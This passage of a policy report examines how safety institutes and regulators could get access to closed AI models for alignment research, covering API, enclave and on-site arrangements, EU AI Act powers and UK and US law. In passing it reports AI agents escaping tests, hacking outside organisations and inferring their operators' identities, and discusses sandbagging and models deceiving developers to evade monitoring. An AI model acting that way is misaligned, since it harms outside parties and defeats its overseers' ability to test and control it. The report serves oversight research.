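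On-site work can also cover training data and internal documents. Neither kind of API provides these, and AISI lacked them in its Mythos 5 investigation. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries, including document review rooms, escorts, staff screening, and temporary accounts that close automatically. They also mention the risk that someone who works with several developers could accidentally carry know-how between them.

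A larger problem is independence, because a developer that checks everything a researcher takes away can delay or remove an unwelcome finding by calling it confidential. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make results useful now that major AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. A sensible minimum for an institute would be a rule, agreed in advance, that lets the developer remove trade secrets but not conclusions.

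A researcher's nationality can also limit access. A US government order in June 2026 suspended access to two Claude models even for Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would also have stopped a British researcher on secondment from working with them.

### Asking the developer to run the institute's code

An institute can also write the experiment and have the developer run it. The institute tests its code on an open-weight model, then sends the code and any training data to the developer. The developer's engineers review the code, adapt it, run it on the closed model and return tables, graphs or a trained probe. The institute doesn't see the weights, and in most cases it doesn't see the activations either.

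This arrangement works for sparse autoencoders and for comparing many checkpoints, because no large files have to leave the building. It can also cover changes to a training run, if the developer agrees to repeat part of the training with different rewards.

Having the developer run experiments for the institute is slow. If each round of review and computing takes two working days, a team gets only ten rounds in 20 working days. A researcher on site might finish that many in an afternoon. The institute should therefore do its exploratory work on an open-weight model and ask the developer to run only the most important experiments.

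The table compares what the five arrangements can support, assuming that the developer cooperates.

| Arrangement | Probes and steering | Sparse autoencoders | Fine-tuning | Comparing checkpoints | Changing a training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research API | Yes | No, too much data to export | No | If the developer hosts them | No |
| Fine-tuning API | No | No | Yes, within its rules on data | Outputs only, if the developer hosts them | No |
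| Secure enclave | Yes, with a fixed program | Difficult at scale | Difficult at scale | Yes, with a fixed program | No |
| On-site work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the developer provides the computing power |
| Developer runs the code | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the developer repeats the training |

### What developers have tried

The o3 study of 2026 is the best-documented case of structured access to a closed model for alignment research. The arrangement was similar to the one in the last row of the table, except that OpenAI's staff were full partners in the research. An institute that wants to check a developer's claims independently may find it harder to get the same help.

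Other recent arrangements give outsiders different kinds of access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, checks people's identities and gives approved security researchers more permissive models. This solves the problem of deciding whom to trust, but it covers only cybersecurity and doesn't open the models' internals. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts and conversations with staff. Together these cases show that developers can vet outsiders, share confidential records and run outsiders' experiments on old checkpoints. Letting an institute read a current model's activations would combine steps that developers have already taken separately.

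### Can the institutes keep what they receive secure?

A developer may doubt that an institute can protect the developer's secrets if the institute has lost control of its own tests. The Mythos 5 incident began on UK AISI's research platform. In April 2026, AISI had also reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on that platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI explained that agents could reveal sensitive information in their requests to outside services. A developer would want to keep a timeline of tests on an unreleased model private.

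The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the Mythos 5 incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, describes the changes AISI made with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. It then resumed most of its evaluations, but called these changes only the first phase of the work.

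These changes address the main failures in July, when agents had open internet access and nobody was watching them. They are also evidence that AISI will interrupt its own work to fix a security problem. But containing an AI agent is a different task from keeping out a foreign intelligence service, so AISI's record so far is not a strong argument for giving it the weights of a frontier model.

It is also not a strong argument for giving AISI less access than private evaluators get, because Irregular's tests reached real systems too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to a failure of operational security. Anthropic responded by improving its containment and monitoring and developing practices for outside evaluators. A developer could require AISI to follow the same practices before opening an activations API to it.

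With structured access, an institute also holds much less that a thief could take: login credentials, the activations it has received and its own results. Credentials are still a weakness. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large amounts of those companies' data. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity and credentials that expire automatically. If someone steals a researcher's login anyway, the developer can cancel it and check its logs to see what the thief took.

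## What access can governments already demand by law?

Structured access depends on the developer's agreement unless a law obliges the developer to cooperate. Under EU law, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models since August 2026, and its rules allow it to ask for the weights. Neither Britain nor the US federal government has a comparable power. The frontier model laws in California and New York require developers to report information but do not give either state access to the models.

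### Requests for information

The EU's powers come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company could try to avoid the Act by not offering its model in Europe.

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission still calls these dialogues a first tool of choice, and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

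The mildest formal power is to request information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. The standard documentation describes the model's architecture, how it was trained, what it was designed to optimise for, and where the training data came from. For the most powerful models, it also covers evaluations and adversarial tests.

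This is outside-the-box access, and it includes some of the information AISI lacked when it investigated Mythos 5. A general description of training methods would probably not have explained why that model attacked a stranger's software project. The Commission could ask for the specific tasks and rewards used in training, but only if it needed them to check compliance with the Act.

Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

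### When can the AI Office evaluate a model?

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. It can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if requests for information have not produced enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, without requesting information first. The article lists an alert from the scientific panel as a particular reason to investigate, but doesn't require one. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

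The power to investigate systemic risks is the more useful one for alignment. The Commission included potential loss of control among these risks in a statement to Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The AI Office could therefore examine whether a particular model evades its developer's oversight. A general study of how such behaviour arises would be harder to justify.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below the threshold. This has little effect on access, since anyone can download its weights, but a closed model trained with as little compute would not be subject to this kind of evaluation unless the Commission designated it.

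### How deep can the access go?

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

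Under the implementing regulation, access may include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify "the system state" while interacting with the model, and can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The regulation's list isn't exhaustive. On paper, this access is far deeper than anything in the published American and British agreements.

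The regulation doesn't define "system state". For a language model, the phrase could naturally include activations, in which case the AI Office could demand what it needs for probes and steering. A developer might argue that the phrase covers only the state of the software around the model, such as the record of a conversation. The dispute would matter less if the AI Office also had the weights, because it could then compute the activations itself.

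The list doesn't include fine-tuning, training data or checkpoints, but someone who can run their own code on the weights can fine-tune the model, and employee-level access could cover the data and checkpoints. It's unclear, though, whether an old checkpoint is part of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", especially if the developer never released it. The regulation requires the developer to provide access and to remove constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation, but it doesn't explicitly require the developer to repeat part of its training with different rewards.

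The main limit is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the AI Office wanted to know how often a model deceives users, a developer could reply that querying the model and reading its full chain of thought would be enough. It could cite AuditBench, where the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. The AI Office would have a stronger case for fine-tuning if it suspected sandbagging, because fine-tuning has recovered abilities that prompting did not reveal.

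A developer could also challenge the list itself. The Act mentions source code but not weights, and the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to give itself powers the Act doesn't grant. The Act's wording is broad enough that this argument may well fail, but a court case could still delay access.

The Commission must specify the means, components, conditions and deadline for access, and it can set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation sets a maximum period of access, so an evaluation could run for months.

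The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This would keep the test questions secret, but it would also remove the records a developer would use to find out what someone with stolen credentials had taken.

### Who could do the work, and what could they keep?

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which matters because the AI Office has only a few dozen people who might do so. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel.

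In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria could count against the organisations with the most experience of frontier models. METR has an agreement with Anthropic, and Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on the o3 study. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but a developer can object to an appointment, and these ties would be obvious grounds for doing so.

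Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. The Act's confidentiality article protects trade secrets and source code, and limits authorities to data strictly necessary for their task. Authorities and outside experts must delete the data once they no longer need it for that purpose, so a team that collected activations for one evaluation could not simply keep them for a later project.

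The Commission normally can't disclose business secrets that it obtains for proceedings that may lead to a fine. If it thinks a claim of secrecy is unjustified, or that disclosure serves an overriding interest, it must give the company a week to object. It can override the objection, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. The Commission can therefore publish results, though the company has several chances to resist.

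### Inspecting AI products and premises

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The Omnibus delayed many rules for high-risk AI systems but left Articles 91 to 94 unchanged. When it was still a proposal, Lawfare noted that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over some AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. These include products made by the same company as the general-purpose model they use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to such a system and explain it. It can also enter business premises, copy records and question staff.

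Questioning staff could reveal things that a model's weights don't, such as why the developer chose a particular reward. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents. If that power covers checkpoints, it would stop a developer from deleting evidence of when an unwanted behaviour first appeared.

But inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their work elsewhere. The AI Office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. These powers are better suited to investigating a suspected violation than to exploratory research on a model.

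### What happens if a developer refuses?

Refusing access to a model is itself punishable. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is

max(3% of annual worldwide turnover, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can do so up to five years after the violation, or longer if it has taken investigative steps in the meantime.

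Article 94, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's regulation on market surveillance. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. It must also give the company at least ten working days to comment first, unless the matter is too urgent. If this applies to a demand for access, a developer normally has at least two weeks to object before it has to give access.

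Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can also ask to see the Commission's file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

A company that refuses access to an AI system can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For model developers, Article 101 mentions periodic payments but lists only fines as penalties. A rich developer might therefore choose to pay the fine rather than give access to its weights.

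A developer would find it harder to accept losing the European market. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings. The Commission would need preliminary evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or another public interest that the Act protects.

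### How has the EU used these powers?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests asked how developers protect their models, allow independent external testing and monitor models after release. The answers could give the AI Office its first systematic comparison of the access developers grant to outsiders.

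The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules on AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 has no such exception, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, so a developer that ignored one of these requests because of its title could be fined.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The August letters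 covered nearly the same subjects, so she may have been describing those.

All of these steps are requests for information, not for access to a model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could also evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports, and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

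Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wrote that information requests alone can't enforce the Act. One reason is that the AI Office has to know what to ask about. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository.

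### Do the powers reach models still in testing?

Alignment researchers often want to examine a model before its release, while the developer can still change it. The Commission says duties concerning systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. On that reading, the AI Office could investigate an unreleased model.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this. He sees the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. A model that has run only in its developer's own tests may not count as placed on the market, even if it has broken into someone else's computers.

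The same doubt could arise over a model offered only outside Europe. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. If the AI Office had demanded access to that model in September, Anthropic could have argued that the model wasn't yet on the EU market. The Commission could have replied that the duties begin during training, but no court has settled the question.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a developer under investigation can say it has shut a model down and now uses a different one. That may remove the immediate danger, but it also weakens the argument for examining the old model, which alignment researchers often need to study to find out what went wrong.

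### What does the Code of Practice add?

Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to open their models to outside evaluators, whom the developers choose themselves. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must normally have both its own staff and independent outsiders evaluate it. The signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

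Signatories to the Code promise that, after releasing a model, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The evaluators should also get both versions' chains of thought, if they exist. A developer can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. The Code also bars developers from training on the evaluators' tests without permission and from retaliating against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly.

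These are valuable terms for behavioural tests, and they offer some protection for unwelcome results. But this list doesn't include activations, gradients or fine-tuning.

For deeper work, an evaluator has to rely on the Code's general promise of appropriate access, a term the Code doesn't define. The most natural reading is that access should suit the method and the risk. An evaluator who wants to build a probe for sandbagging can argue that only access to activations is appropriate. The developer can answer that a different test would do, or that the security risk is too high. Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access could help settle such arguments, but they don't bind signatories.

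The Code mainly gives the AI Office documents, namely signatories' safety frameworks and a report on each model's risks. To examine the model itself, the Office still has to get the developer's cooperation or invoke Article 92.

### Britain has no power to compel access

AISI has no equivalent of Article 92. In a House of Lords debate on 16 July 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer complained that the institute could not compel companies to engage with it. The minister answered that the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred rules for particular sectors. Such rules suit AI in hospitals or schools better than frontier models, because a flaw introduced by a frontier model's developer may affect every sector that uses the model.

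In the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, reminded the government in June 2026 that it still hadn't produced them (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

In the same debate, Lord Tarassenko proposed making AISI an independent statutory body. He worried that a future government could repurpose or close it overnight, because it is only a unit within a department. He had drafted a private member's bill to make the change, but it wasn't drawn in the ballot that gives such bills time in Parliament. The bill would cover testing models before and after release, and advising the government and Parliament.

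A statutory footing would protect AISI from British ministers, but it wouldn't by itself give it a right of access to any model. Tarassenko didn't mention a power to compel access when he described the bill. Even an independent institute could have lost access in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold back their models.

Other peers did ask for legal requirements. Baroness Alexander wanted the government to mandate testing of high-risk AI before deployment, "as the US has now done". She was mistaken, because the American order set up a voluntary framework. Lord Taylor, who described the order more accurately, asked Britain to make its own version mandatory.

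Lord Young opposed new regulation, arguing that it would favour large companies and that developers have a commercial reason to take safety seriously. As evidence for the second point, he said that Anthropic had voluntarily given AISI its Mythos model. His example is some evidence that developers would volunteer a finished model for testing, but much weaker evidence that they would volunteer activations or training records.

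On 7 September, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill the same month.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that this agreement should come before a British bill. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a compact with independent checks on AI. Even if other governments agree, neither British nor foreign developers would have a new duty to give AISI access to their models until Parliament legislated.

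### American laws require reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model.

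The state also receives some information that the public doesn't. Developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. One type of incident directly concerns alignment research: a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the law entitles the office only to a report of the incident, not to run the model and investigate the cause.

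New York's RAISE Act is similar. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

Neither law gives the state a right to query a model, read its activations or obtain its weights. A state attorney general who sues a developer can ask a court to order the developer to disclose evidence, but the evidence would be for the lawsuit and would come after something had already gone wrong.

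### Federal bills would go further

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to provide information on request, which could include a model's code, training data, weights and training details. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

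The bill's list of materials explicitly includes training data, while the EU's list is vague about it. The programme would also examine the risk of losing control of AI, so it is closer to alignment than the White House's voluntary framework, which selects models by their hacking skills. But the bill would give access to the Department of Energy, so CAISI would still depend on voluntary agreements unless the department involved it. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

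Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on 24 September 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The department already houses CAISSI, so a board there might more easily use the centre's experience. For alignment research, the size of the penalties would matter less than whether Congress gave the board a right to examine models.

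| Law or bill | Body | Depth of access | Permitted purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Documents and information | Checking compliance and supporting the scientific panel | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; first requests sent that month |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office or appointed experts | Up to weights and employee-level access | Checking compliance and investigating systemic risks | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
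| EU Digital Omnibus | AI Office | Certain AI systems, records, staff explanations and premises in the EU | Checking compliance | In force since July 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators chosen by developers | Fullest and least restricted versions, with chains of thought; deeper access where "appropriate" | Assessing systemic risks | Voluntary to sign |
| Lord Tarassenko's proposed bill | UK AISI | No power to compel access in his outline | Testing models and advising the government and Parliament | Not drawn in the ballot |
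| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Reports only | Monitoring catastrophic risks and incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Reports only | Overseeing safety frameworks and incidents | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | US Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights and training details | Testing for dangers including loss of control | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |

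## Would a legal power of access be enough for alignment research?

A legal power of access would help most with studies of a finished model, because an institute could insist on access that a developer can now withhold. It would help less with research on how unwanted aims arise in training, which depends on records the developer may not have kept and on engineers who know how to use them.

### The case for compulsion

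The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. This committee of MPs argues that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will get new models before release or learn of incidents. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked for "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers" in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). According to Computer Weekly, another committee of MPs had already raised concerns in 2024 about reports that AISI couldn't get some developers' models.

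A developer can't withdraw from a statute as it can from a memorandum. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House's request in September 2026 covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Because it was only a request, a legal duty to AISI would have given a developer a good reason to decline it.

A legal power can also change what developers offer voluntarily. In a simple model, a developer agrees to a request if

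c < b + q · F,

where c is the cost of giving access, b is the benefit of cooperating, q is the probability that refusing leads to a fine, and F is the size of the fine. Suppose opening a model's activations would cost a developer €5 million and earn it €2 million worth of goodwill. Without a statute, F is zero and the developer refuses. With a possible fine of €600 million, the EU maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, even a 1% chance of a fine adds €6 million to the right-hand side, and the developer agrees. The institute never has to use its power. But if the law doesn't clearly cover activations, q may be close to zero, and the developer can safely refuse.

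A statute would also treat developers alike. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence what evaluators publish and when. A developer that cooperates also risks bad publicity that it could avoid by refusing access. For example, AISI published how often Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code in its simulated challenges. The comparison didn't include other developers' models, though those developers may not have refused access.

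Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. An institute can't ask for a model it doesn't know about, so a statute would need to make developers report models they use only internally, as well as give the institute access to them. It should also explicitly cover unreleased models, to avoid a dispute like the one over whether the EU's power covers them.

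The AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't called for a legal power to compel access. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as emerging earlier, during development, which strengthens the case for access to internal models. But AISI also wrote there that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and preferred an industry-wide effort on best practice. It was writing about technical practices in general, so it wasn't specifically rejecting a power of access. AISI published the statement on 12 October, a day after the Telegraph reported that the White House had lifted its restriction. AISI depends on developers' consent and has good reason not to threaten them, so the statement is weak evidence that it doesn't need legal powers.

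Ministers have also favoured voluntary access. Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. The government's earlier plan to put AISI on a statutory footing was meant to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

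### Checking compliance is different from research

Regulators usually get powers of access to check whether a company is obeying the law. A researcher studying why reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning may not suspect any company of breaking the law. The EU's evaluation power is likewise limited to compliance and systemic risks (the text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*), and a court that saw the AI Act as product legislation might interpret both narrowly.

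The best reply is that legislators can choose a different purpose. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, academia and civil society, called for AISI to be free to evaluate models where this would advance scientific understanding. It didn't propose compelling access for that purpose, but the EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks. The objection therefore counts against relying on Article 92 for alignment research, but not against compulsion in general.

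### Foreign developers and foreign governments

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants statutory powers but acknowledges that most of the best models come from American and Chinese firms "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". A British law could apply to any company that sells its models in Britain, as the EU's does in Europe, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But enforcing an order is much harder when the weights and the engineers are in California.

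The US government might also resist. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* gives CAISSI the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". American officials could use this wording to oppose a British demand for activations. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was also dictating which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Washington ordered a developer to refuse AISI, the developer would have to break one country's law, probably Britain's.

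A developer might also withhold its models from Britain to avoid the law. Suppose Britain provides 3% of a developer's €20 billion turnover. Leaving would cost the developer €600 million a year in sales, so it would make little sense to leave if providing access cost €5 million. The developer might still leave if it thought access put its weights at serious risk, or if it wanted to discourage other countries from passing similar laws. A more plausible protest would be to release each model in Britain a few weeks late, which would cost less than leaving.

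These problems are serious for Britain acting alone. They are smaller for the EU, which has a larger market, and smaller still for the US Congress, which could bind American developers directly.

### Would developers do only the legal minimum?

The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to become an independent statutory body but not a regulator, warning that if it became one, "this trusted position would be undermined". Losing trust would especially harm research on training. A developer ordered to hand over four checkpoints could comply without mentioning that a grader had malfunctioned between the second and the third. Researchers might then mistake the bug's effect for the gradual growth of an unwanted aim. In the o3 study, Apollo could ask its partners at OpenAI about such details.

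Legal power doesn't remove the need to trust the developer either. Brundage and colleagues think audits that could rule out significant deception by the company are not yet feasible. An institute might not notice if a reluctant developer gave it a subtly different model.

The legal power could be kept separate from the researchers who benefit from it. The Tony Blair Institute mentions Britain's National Data Guardian, who gives guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. Similarly, a regulator could order access to a model and AISI's researchers could carry out the study. Developers might still treat AISI as part of the regulator, particularly if its findings led to fines.

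A stronger reply is that the institutes have little deep access to lose. But they have early access, unfiltered models and conversations with staff, and a badly designed law could put these at risk. In the EU, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary Code of Practice despite the AI Act's penalties, which is modest evidence that legal duties and cooperation can coexist. Cooperation will face a harder test when the AI Office demands access to a model against its developer's wishes.

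### Staff, computing and security

A legal right to examine models is of little use to an institute that lacks the skills to do it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers the right skills necessary for managing AI safety. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments' "technical expertise, capacity, and agility". Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

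Staffing these studies would be difficult but possible for the AI Office. If each study needs four people for three months, one study a year on each of ten models would require ten full-time researchers, about a quarter of the office's 38-person safety team. That team also has to check companies' documents and respond to incidents.

Governments could get some of this capacity from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposes that these centres help to assess frontier models. They already have technical staff, secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on developers for funding. Liu's proposal is about testing models' hacking skills, so the centres might need to hire people for alignment research. Structured access would also reduce the computing and security an institute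 needs. When an institute lacks capacity, it therefore makes more sense to fund it before giving it extensive powers than to deny it access permanently.

### Three studies under the EU's power

The test below and the clauses derived from it are this report's own analysis, and no court has ruled on these cases. Suppose the AI Office wants to study a closed model that is on the EU market and poses systemic risk.

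A three-month project that fits a probe for sandbagging and checks it by steering would be a reasonable investigation of systemic risk, because sandbagging could make a dangerous model look safe. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, which would let the AI Office compute and change the activations itself, and the EU rules set no maximum period for access. If the developer argued that prompting would be enough, the AI Office could reply that prompting failed to expose a sandbagging model in AISI's auditing game.

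The EU power therefore probably permits the probe study, but its request procedure could make the study harder to carry out. Article 92 requires each request to state its purpose and reasons, as Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* shows. If the researchers found in the sixth week that their probe was really detecting evaluation awareness, they might need a new request to investigate further. A research statute should let them pursue such a finding without a new request and guarantee access to the same model version throughout the study.

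It should also let them keep the finished probe, even if they have to delete the activations after the evaluation. A probe for 4,096 activations is only 4,097 numbers, including the bias. At two bytes each, they take about 8 KB and reveal very little about the model.

The AI Office's power to fine-tune the model is less certain because the regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning. The office could argue that it needed fine-tuning to find out whether the model was hiding a dangerous ability, and with the weights it could do the training itself. If the developer persuaded the Commission that an interface for reading activations was enough, the office couldn't train the model and the study would be impossible.

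Building model organisms from the closed model would be harder to justify. Suppose the researchers trained copies of it to deceive users, then tested whether a probe could identify those copies. The developer could say that they were no longer evaluating "the general-purpose AI model concerned", because they had made the copies themselves. A broader statute would need to allow fine-tuning explicitly, including on examples of deception that an ordinary service would reject. It should also require the institute to isolate the copies and delete them afterwards.

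The EU's power is least suited to a study of training checkpoints like the one on o3. The AI Office could argue that checkpoints are covered by citing the Commission's view that duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle. But Article 92 doesn't require developers to save checkpoints, so they may have been deleted before the Office demands access. The researchers would also need the graders and tasks from the training run, and someone who could explain how they worked. They might need the developer to repeat part of the run, which the regulation doesn't explicitly require.

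Saving the checkpoints would be cheap. For a model with a trillion weights, 20 checkpoints at two bytes per weight take 40 TB. To resume training from them, a developer would instead store a precise copy of each weight and two running averages, at

4 + 8 = 12 bytes per weight,

or 240 TB for all 20. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, two years of storage costs about $19,000 for the smaller set and $115,000 for the larger one. Security is a better reason for a developer to object, because every checkpoint is a complete copy of a capable model.

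### What should a research access law contain?

The three studies and the objections point to seven clauses. The periods in the table are starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | What it should provide | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research purpose | A right to study how models acquire unintended aims and how to detect or correct them, without suspicion of a violation | Article 92 covers only compliance and systemic risks |
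| Duration | At least three months with an unchanged version, and extensions when the findings justify them | Probes take time to build and may fail after an update |
| Fine-tuning | Training of isolated copies on the institute's own data, with a custom loss where needed | The EU rules don't mention fine-tuning |
| Retention of checkpoints | Storage of regularly spaced checkpoints, with their tasks, graders and logs, for two years | Developers can delete the evidence |
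| Engineering support | A named engineer, a fixed number of hours, and repeat training runs where feasible | Files alone may be impossible to interpret |
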